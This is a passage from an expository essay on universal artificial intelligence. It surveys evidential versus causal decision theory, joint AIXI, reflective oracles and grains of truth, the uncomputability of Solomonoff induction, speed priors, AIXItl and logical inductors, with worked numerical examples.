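Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, represent those facts by a hidden state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a percept e. Evidential decision theory predicts the percept by conditioning on the action:

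P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a), summed over all s.

Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention from outside, which can't reveal anything about a state it doesn't affect:

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s), summed over all s.

The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, evidential theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because its expected value is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 in either case. With these prizes, the theories give different answers whenever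 the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Evidential theory looks worse in an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Suppose 30% of people who pet a kitten have the parasite, compared with 10% of those who don't and 20% overall. Petting a kitten is worth 1 unit, and having the parasite is worth −10.

| | Pet the kitten | Leave it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential value | 1 − 3 = −2 | −1 |
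| Causal value | 1 − 2 = −1 | −2 |

An evidential agent leaves the kitten alone to avoid bad news, although petting it can't cause an infection.

Everitt and colleagues extend causal and evidential decision theory to agents that act repeatedly over a fixed lifetime. All these agents treat their past actions as evidence about the hidden state. Causal theory has one natural extension, but evidential theory has two. An action-evidential agent predicts the next percept from the history and its next action. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on everything it plans to do afterwards.

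This difference can change a decision. Suppose a doctor will test the agent for the parasite today, and the kitten arrives tomorrow. Once the agent knows the result, petting the kitten can't bring more bad news, so the agent plans to pet it whatever the test shows. The agent can buy insurance for 2.5 units that pays 10 units today if the test is positive. A policy-evidential agent treats its plan for tomorrow as evidence, estimates a 30% chance of a positive test and buys the insurance. An action-evidential agent uses the overall rate of 20% and declines, as a causal agent does.

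### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens if an agent simply applies M to the whole history, predicting its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. They call this agent joint AIXI. It still plans ahead to maximise expected reward, but its actions now affect its beliefs. After the history h and a possible next action a, the weight of hypothesis ν is

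w_ν · ν(ha) / M(ha),

where ν(ha) includes the probability that ν gave to each of the agent's actions. Hypotheses that expected the action gain weight and the others lose it.

For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. The first gives the agent a 0.9 probability of going left and predicts a reward of 1 whatever it does. The second gives it a 0.1 probability of going left and predicts a reward of 0 whatever it does. When joint AIXI considers going left, the first hypothesis's weight rises to 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.9. The expected reward for going right is 0.1. Joint AIXI therefore goes left, even though the choice has no effect on the reward under either hypothesis. AIXI would value both actions at 0.5. Joint AIXI resembles the action-evidential agent because it conditions on its next action but not on its later plans.

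Treating actions as data can also make joint AIXI worse at learning. In an environment that copies each action back as the next percept, AIXI's mixture always gives the correct percepts at least some fixed positive probability, by domination. But for joint AIXI, the actions and percepts form a sequence of doubled bits, which unnormalised M can fail to predict (see the section on calibration). Wyeth and Hutter deduce that for some infinite sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts tends to zero. Joint AIXI's predictions therefore don't dominate AIXI's.

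In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, but Joint AIXI chooses its own and might never produce the sequence an adversary would choose. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether Joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Normalising M removes the failure for deterministic environments. If the next percept is a computable function of the history and the latest action, the normalised probability of the correct percept tends to one, whoever chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter expect that this result doesn't extend to random environments, but haven't proved it.

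They also describe a mixture that avoids the problem in another way. It turns each hypothesis about the whole history into an environment that predicts percepts from the history so far and the latest action. It updates the weights of these environments using only the percepts, so predicting the agent's actions correctly doesn't raise a hypothesis's weight. This mixture dominates AIXI's, up to a constant factor.

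### Predicting other predictors

Another difficulty is that AIXI's hypotheses do not include any environment that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any environment in its mixture. An agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies that the other agents follow. In a repeated game with known rules, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if every player's prior has a grain of truth and every player responds optimally to its beliefs. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

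It is hard to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example based on the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For each t, the class contains a policy that cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, then defects forever. It also contains a policy with no time limit, which defects only after the other player does. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies the opponent follows, the best response is also in the class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside it.

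A class that contains every computable policy leads to self-reference, because a policy could predict what it is about to do and then do the opposite. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano addressed this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine T print 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where T can flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is greater than p, and no if the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random.

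A machine can query an oracle about whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answered yes more than half the time, the machine would usually print 0, so the oracle would have to answer no every time, which is a contradiction. Answering no more than half the time leads to a contradiction in the same way. The only consistent oracle therefore answers yes or no with equal probability, and the machine prints 1 exactly half the time.

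The same reasoning leads to equilibrium play. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Each player asks the oracle whether the other will choose heads with probability greater than 1/2, then makes the choice more likely to win. If the second player favoured heads, the first would always choose heads, and the second would then always choose tails, which is a contradiction. Favouring tails leads to a similar contradiction. Both players must therefore choose heads exactly half the time, as in the game's Nash equilibrium.

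Leike and colleagues define their class of policies using machines with access to a reflective oracle. The oracle assigns any lost probability to 0 or 1 in a consistent way, so every machine's forecasts sum to one. A machine with the oracle can mix the forecasts of all such machines and compare the values of its own actions. The class therefore contains the best responses, as well as every computable policy.

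The original proof that reflective oracles exist was not constructive, but Leike and colleagues found a limit-computable reflective oracle. Their algorithm considers the first k questions, allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs each machine for k steps. It checks in finite time whether a set of answers violates the rules, then tries to extend the surviving sets to k + 1 questions with finer probabilities. A reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem, because the random answers it is allowed to give hide the information needed to do so.

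If the players must also learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee that Bayesian agents converge to an equilibrium, because they may explore too little, as AIXI can. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work with limit-computable strategies that have a grain of truth for any computable game.

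An AIXI agent with a reflective oracle can include others like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because it can be approximated more easily than AIXI has been shown to be. The approach's main weakness is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how such an agent would handle improving its own program.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks only one step ahead, choosing the action with the highest expected reward on the assumption that it will then act as it predicts. Its guarantees require that its class of policies contain an optimal one, and a reflective oracle can provide such a class. But Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, giving each pair of a policy π and an environment ν the weight 2^(−K(π))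 · 2^(−K(ν)). It therefore learns nothing from its own actions about the environment, including other agents that may be running the same program.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop this assumption of independence. Each hypothesis their agents consider describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy. The prior over these universes favours short programs, and reflective oracles provide a grain of truth. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents of the same complexity, because the program can reuse much of one agent's code for the other. Under this prior, an agent's policy is therefore informative about its surroundings before the agent has any data.

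Suppose an agent's program has 1,000 bits, and specifying that the other player runs the same program takes 20 more. With independent priors, the probability that the other player is an exact copy would be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which no realistic amount of evidence could overcome. With the joint prior, it is about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. Suppose also that the only alternative hypothesis is that the other player chooses at random between two options. Each time it makes the same choice as the agent in an identical situation, the odds that it is a copy double, so after 20 matches they are about even.

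The two then play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If r is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, an evidential agent values cooperating at 3r and defecting at r + 5(1 − r), so it cooperates when r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With a 50% chance that the other player is a copy, r is 0.75 and the agent cooperates. After one fewer match, r would be about 0.67 and the agent would defect.

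A causal agent defects in both cases because its choice has no effect on the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential answer as rational for agents that are part of the world, where similarities between agents are facts like any others. They argue that these similarities are common because agents may share a designer or ancestor, or find the same solution to the same problem. But the same reasoning also leads an agent to leave the kitten alone, so anyone who accepts it for copies needs to accept it for parasites too or explain the difference.

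Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response given the true similarities between the agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, it is the best response given what the agent believes about those similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if they have a grain of truth. Convergence doesn't guarantee cooperation, because an agent that always defects gets no direct evidence about what a similar agent would do if it cooperated. It can therefore go on forever mistakenly believing that the other agent wouldn't cooperate in return, much as AIXI can keep mistaken beliefs about actions it never tries.

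## Computing an approximation

No program can compute M's forecasts or AIXI's actions, so anyone who wants to use them has to compute an approximation. Each approximation lacks some of the guarantees in the earlier sections.

### No computable predictor learns everything

Putnam's argument from the first section applies to every replacement. For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence z by always choosing the next symbol with the lower forecast probability, or 0 in a tie. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol of z, so it never learns z.

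The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. In the toy mixture of A, B and C, the weights before any data are 65 for a 0 and 32 for a 1, so z begins with 1. Only C is consistent with this, and it always gives each symbol a probability of one half, so z is 10000… If we add a 9-bit program that prints 1 and then 0s to repair the mixture, this program and C together give a 0 a probability of 17/33 after the first 1, so the second symbol of z becomes 1. Only C is consistent with that, and the new z is 110000… As Ebtekar and colleagues note, adding many such programs greatly increases the computing time, and some predictor that takes about as long to run will still do infinitely better on some sequence.

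A mixture of all computable measures would learn every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff had already noticed in 1964 that this mixture is uncomputable.

### Levin's escape and where it fails

Functions on whole numbers have a similar problem. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that always return an answer, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that run forever. If fₙ(n) never returns an answer, neither does g(n), so g can be on the list.

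Levin took the same approach to probabilities. A program can list all monotone machines if the machines are allowed to stop printing, and one of the semimeasures they generate, M, is universal.

But this makes only M(x) approximable from below, and a forecaster needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x). As a search finds more programs, the estimates of both numbers grow, so their ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter first proved that no program can approximate these forecasts from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof.

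Suppose such a program existed. We run it on 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel until it establishes that, after one of these strings, M gives another 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because M learns the sequence of all 1s. We then add a 0 to that string and search again through longer and longer runs of 1s after the 0. Repeating this produces a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and just before each 0, M gives a 1 a probability above one half. M would therefore fail to learn a computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

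Normalising M makes it slightly harder to approximate, because even the probabilities of whole strings can then no longer be approximated from below. If they could, lower bounds on all the other n-bit strings would give an upper bound on any one of them, since the normalised probabilities of all n-bit strings sum to one. The normalised M would then be computable, which Putnam's argument rules out.

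Sterkenburg points out that even if we count every limit-computable predictor as a legitimate method, none of them is universal, because we can repeat Putnam's construction using an oracle for the halting problem. The same problem recurs with every stronger oracle.

### How far from computable?

Leike and Hutter worked out how much help a computer would need to find these quantities. A halting oracle is a device that can determine whether any given ordinary program halts. An asterisk in the table means that the proof covers at least one reference machine, but not necessarily all.

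| Quantity | What is enough to find it | What is not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M(x) | Approximation from below | Ordinary computation |
| M's forecasts | Limit computation | Approximation from below or above |
| Normalised M and its forecasts | Limit computation | Approximation from below or above |
| M without programs that stop printing | Approximation from above with a halting oracle | Limit computation* |
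| AIXI's best action, recursive value | Limit computation with a halting oracle | Ordinary computation* |
| An action within a fixed margin of the best, recursive value | Limit computation | Ordinary computation* |
| AIXI's best action, older value | Limit computation with a stronger oracle | Limit computation* |
| An action within a fixed margin of the best, older value | Limit computation with a halting oracle | Limit computation* |

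Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's extra difficulty to two causes. The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Increasingly accurate estimates may never establish that they are equal, so the agent can't tell whether to keep comparing them. The agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a fixed margin of the best. The second cause is the older definition of value, which counts rewards only in histories that never end, and no finite computation can confirm that a history never ends.

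Limit computation is still of little use to someone who needs a forecast today, because they must decide when to stop improving the current guess. Sterkenburg notes that if they decide by a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. If the rule isn't computable, they can't follow it. If we drop the requirement of computability, he sees little reason to prefer M to a mixture of all computable measures, which loses no probability.

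### Neth's dilemma

The usual defence of Solomonoff induction answers machine dependence by appealing to merging, and incomputability by appealing to approximation. Neth objects that defenders can't use both answers together, because computable approximations to M need not merge (see the third section).

Merging requires the predictors to agree about which events have probability zero. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different predictors may exclude different sequences. For example, suppose one person's search finds programs A and C, and another's finds B and C. If the data are all 0s, the first person's probability of another 0 tends to one. B fails at the fifth symbol, so the second person forecasts one half from the sixth symbol onwards, and the two forecasts never converge.

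One reply is that the person's real beliefs are M's probabilities, and the approximations are only tools for estimating them. But it is hard to see what would make this true of a person or machine whose behaviour is always computable.

Another reply is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Their predictions would merge, but they would all exclude some of the same computable sequences in advance, and M was supposed not to exclude any computable sequence.

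A more modest reply seems better to me. If the data come from a source that both approximations include, both will converge to it with probability one, so they can disagree indefinitely only if at least one of them lacks the source. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* expects such cases to be rare, by analogy with the search for small programs that run for an extremely long time before halting. Most programs checked in that search clearly halt or clearly run forever, and very few are hard to decide. This intuition about which problems come up in practice gives no way to tell in advance whether a particular source is missing.

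The advice to approximate M also needs to be more specific. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M, so an approximation needs its own guarantee. This is because we can design a universal machine on which a short search finds only that predictor.

### Charging programs for their running time

The simplest way to search through programs is to run them all in turn, a little at a time, which is called dovetailing. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a version called FAST. In phase i, it runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. A program that prints x in t steps therefore finishes in the first phase i that is at least

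|p| + log₂ t.

The lowest value of this sum over all programs for x is called Kt(x). It is a version of Kolmogorov complexity that adds one bit for each doubling of the running time.

Jürgen Schmidhuber used this search to define the speed prior, a computable alternative to M. *The New AI* starts from the postulate that all strings that take longer than t steps to compute should together have a probability at most proportional to 1/t. Filan and colleagues studied Schmidhuber's prior and proposed another, which satisfies the same postulate:

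S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over the minimal programs p for x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. If x takes longer than t steps to compute, every term in its sum is below 2^(−|p|)/t. Kraft's inequality then limits the total for all such strings to 1/t. (We count only the shortest such beginning of each sequence, to avoid counting the same probability twice.)

Suppose a 10-bit program takes a million steps to print the data and a 20-bit program takes a thousand. M gives the shorter program 1,024 times as much weight as the longer one. S gives them almost equal weight, because the shorter program is a thousand times slower. Schmidhuber's prior equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x). It counts length twice, so it gives the shorter program about 1,049 times as much weight.

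S satisfies a weaker form of M's regret bound. Each term in the sum is a lower bound on S(x), so the total log loss of S is at most |p| + log₂ t(p, x). If a 100-bit program prints n symbols in n² steps, the log loss of S over a million symbols is at most 140 bits, compared with 100 for M. The extra term, 40 bits here, grows only logarithmically with n.

Filan and colleagues extend this to random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length). Hutter's bound on the extra loss from decisions still holds for these sources, but D, which was bounded before, now grows with the logarithm of n. For Schmidhuber's prior, they prove such a bound only for sequences without randomness. The same proof fails for random sources because the random bits a program copies add to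 its length, and that length enters Schmidhuber's prior twice.

Neither prior is practical. Schmidhuber's takes exponential time to compute and S takes doubly exponential time, although on sequences computable in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's takes polynomial time and S takes exponential time. Putnam's argument shows why neither can run in polynomial time on all data. If one could, the sequence built to defeat it would also be computable in polynomial time, but the prior is guaranteed to learn such sequences.

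### AIXI with limits on length and time

Hutter's AIXItl chooses actions using only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the method "best vote". Each program proposes an action and rates it by estimating the program's own future reward under AIXI's mixture.

A program could win every vote by giving itself a very high rating, so *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* admits only programs with a proof, shorter than some fixed length, that they never overrate themselves. Suppose one admitted program proposes going left with a rating of 0.6, another admitted program proposes going right with a rating of 0.8, and a third program proposes going left with a rating of 0.95 but has no such proof. AIXItl goes right because 0.8 is the highest rating among the admitted programs.

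AIXItl's rating is therefore at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This guarantee excludes even a very good policy if nobody can prove that its ratings are never too high. The ratings are also relative to AIXI's mixture, so a dogmatic prior causes the same problem as before. The method also has to run up to about 2ˡ programs for every action. For programs of 100 bits, which is very short for real software, that is about 10³⁰ programs.

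### Neural networks

Some researchers argue that large neural networks already approximate M, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) presents this as a theorem. Wan and Mei combine a trained language model with a method that turns good forecasts into short codes, which gives a set of programs that print a text x. Adding up the weights of these programs gives a lower bound on M(x), and better forecasts raise the bound. But any compression program gives a lower bound in the same way, and Wan and Mei don't prove how close theirs is to M(x). Their further claim about next-word forecasts relies on a series of approximate equalities. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a more limited theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues, who proved that random settings of a wide network are biased towards functions that a much narrower network can compute. Nobody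 has shown that this bias extends to short programs in general. A trained network that computes its forecasts in finite time is also a computable predictor, so it can't learn every computable sequence.

Experiments suggest that neural networks favour simple functions. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who set the weights of small networks at random and recorded which functions the networks computed. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs with a time limit, and the networks made good predictions on new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data don't determine how a network behaves on new inputs, so the networks must also have had a helpful bias before training. Sterkenburg accepts that such biases are worth studying, but doubts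 that comparing them with M adds much, because every predictor favours data that are simple by some measure.

### Betting on mathematics

M and AIXI also assume that a reasoner knows the result of every computation. This assumption failed in the case of Mercury's orbit, where physicists had to work out what general relativity implied. Ordinary probability theory has the same problem. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a consistent Bayesian must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated the digit.

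*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats a statement's probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A separate process publishes theorems day by day, and traders buy and sell shares at the current prices.

A trader is a program that runs in polynomial time and decides each day what to buy and sell. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at an exact threshold. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to the statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable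 market that no trader can exploit.

For example, suppose a program prints a single number, and the market prices both "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will owe at most $1, because the claims can't both be true. If the market keeps making this mistake about other programs, the trader can make at least 20 cents each time without waiting for any program to finish. Or suppose the market prices each claim of the form "digit n of π is a 7" at 30 cents, while about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells these shares makes an average of 20 cents on each. To avoid exploitation, the market must eventually correct both mistakes.

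The algorithm that sets the prices resembles a mixture of programs. Each day it combines a finite number of traders into a single firm, giving a smaller share to traders further down the list and limiting how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. A price is too low if the firm would buy at it, and too high if the firm would sell. Suitable prices exist by a fixed-point theorem, because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices. If any trader could gain without limit, the firm could too, and the prices prevent that.

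### What logical inductors achieve

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every statement converges, and that the limits obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program lists only provable statements, the market eventually starts giving them high prices as they are listed, often long before anyone could prove them.

"Logical Induction" also proves a form of calibration. The result covers statements priced between 30 and 40 cents in an efficiently generated list, where each statement is eventually proved or refuted. If there are infinitely many such statements and the fraction that are true converges, its limit is between 30% and 40%. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still keeps returning to that range, or arbitrarily close to it. Dawid's theorem showed only that Bayesians are certain of their own calibration, whereas this result is about how many of the statements are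 actually true.

The calibration theorem for logical inductors is consistent with the proof that every deterministic forecaster is miscalibrated on some sequence, because the adversary in that proof relies on a sharp threshold and the theorem slightly blurs the ends of each price range. The blurring matters for statements that refer to their own price, such as "on day n, this statement costs less than 50 cents." If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders could profit by buying it, and if the price were clearly above, they could profit by selling. The price therefore tends to 50 cents as n grows, much as a reflective oracle answers at random about a machine designed to contradict it.

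Logical inductors also do at least as well as M in one sense. We can add symbols for the bits of an unknown sequence, without any axioms about them, and take the limit of the price of "the sequence begins with x". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this limit is at least a fixed positive constant times M(x) for every x, and that no constant multiple of M(x) is at least the limit for every x. This doesn't contradict Putnam, because the limits are not computable. The prices on any given day are computable, so someone who forecasts each bit using the prices from a day chosen by a computable rule will still fail on some computable sequence.

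Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarise the result as a single criterion that implies many desirable properties. But the criterion doesn't limit how long any of these properties takes to appear. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days, so it could give every statement an absurd price for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days. M has a similar weakness, because we can make its early forecasts arbitrary by choosing a suitable reference machine. Once we fix the machine, however, domination gives a definite bound on M's total loss. The 2016 paper calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and concedes that it has poor convergence bounds, uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select what to reason about.

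### Worlds that no formal prior covers

Wei Dai argues in *Open Problems* that even unlimited computation would leave a gap. One of his arguments uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own statements. If it could, it could express "this statement is false", which leads to a contradiction. This is why the second-order logic in the third section couldn't describe the alien's truth-deciding device. A richer language could describe that device, but not one that decides the truth of the richer language's own statements.

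Dai's other argument uses Berry's paradox, in which the nine-word phrase "the smallest number not nameable in under ten words" seems to name that very number. Take any probability distribution P over finite strings, and let x be the first string with a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many strings can have a higher probability. We have just described x in a sentence, so by Occam's razor it should be much more probable than 1/3↑↑↑3. But x has almost no probability under P by definition, so P can't fully capture Occam's razor.

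Commenters replied that Solomonoff induction doesn't count this sentence as a description, because nobody can compute x from it unless P is computable, and no universal distribution is. That removes the contradiction for M. Dai answered that we can't be sure the physical world is computable. If some device could find x and display it, someone using P would still consider the result practically impossible.

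The gap may matter little for forecasting. Suppose aliens offer to tell us which programs halt. M gives no weight to the hypothesis that their device solves the halting problem, but one commenter notes that M can still learn to predict that a program will keep running whenever the aliens say it never halts. This rule is computable given their answers, so M's predictions can come to follow those answers without a hypothesis that explains how the aliens know.

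Dai wants more than this, namely a method that gives some probability to such a device for every formal language, or a good reason to give it none. Another commenter doubts that this demand makes sense, because whatever collection of languages we choose, no language in it can define the truths of the whole collection. With a larger language, we could assess the first alien's claim fairly, but another alien could then make a claim that the larger language couldn't express, just as each program added to the toy mixture produced a new sequence that the mixture couldn't learn.
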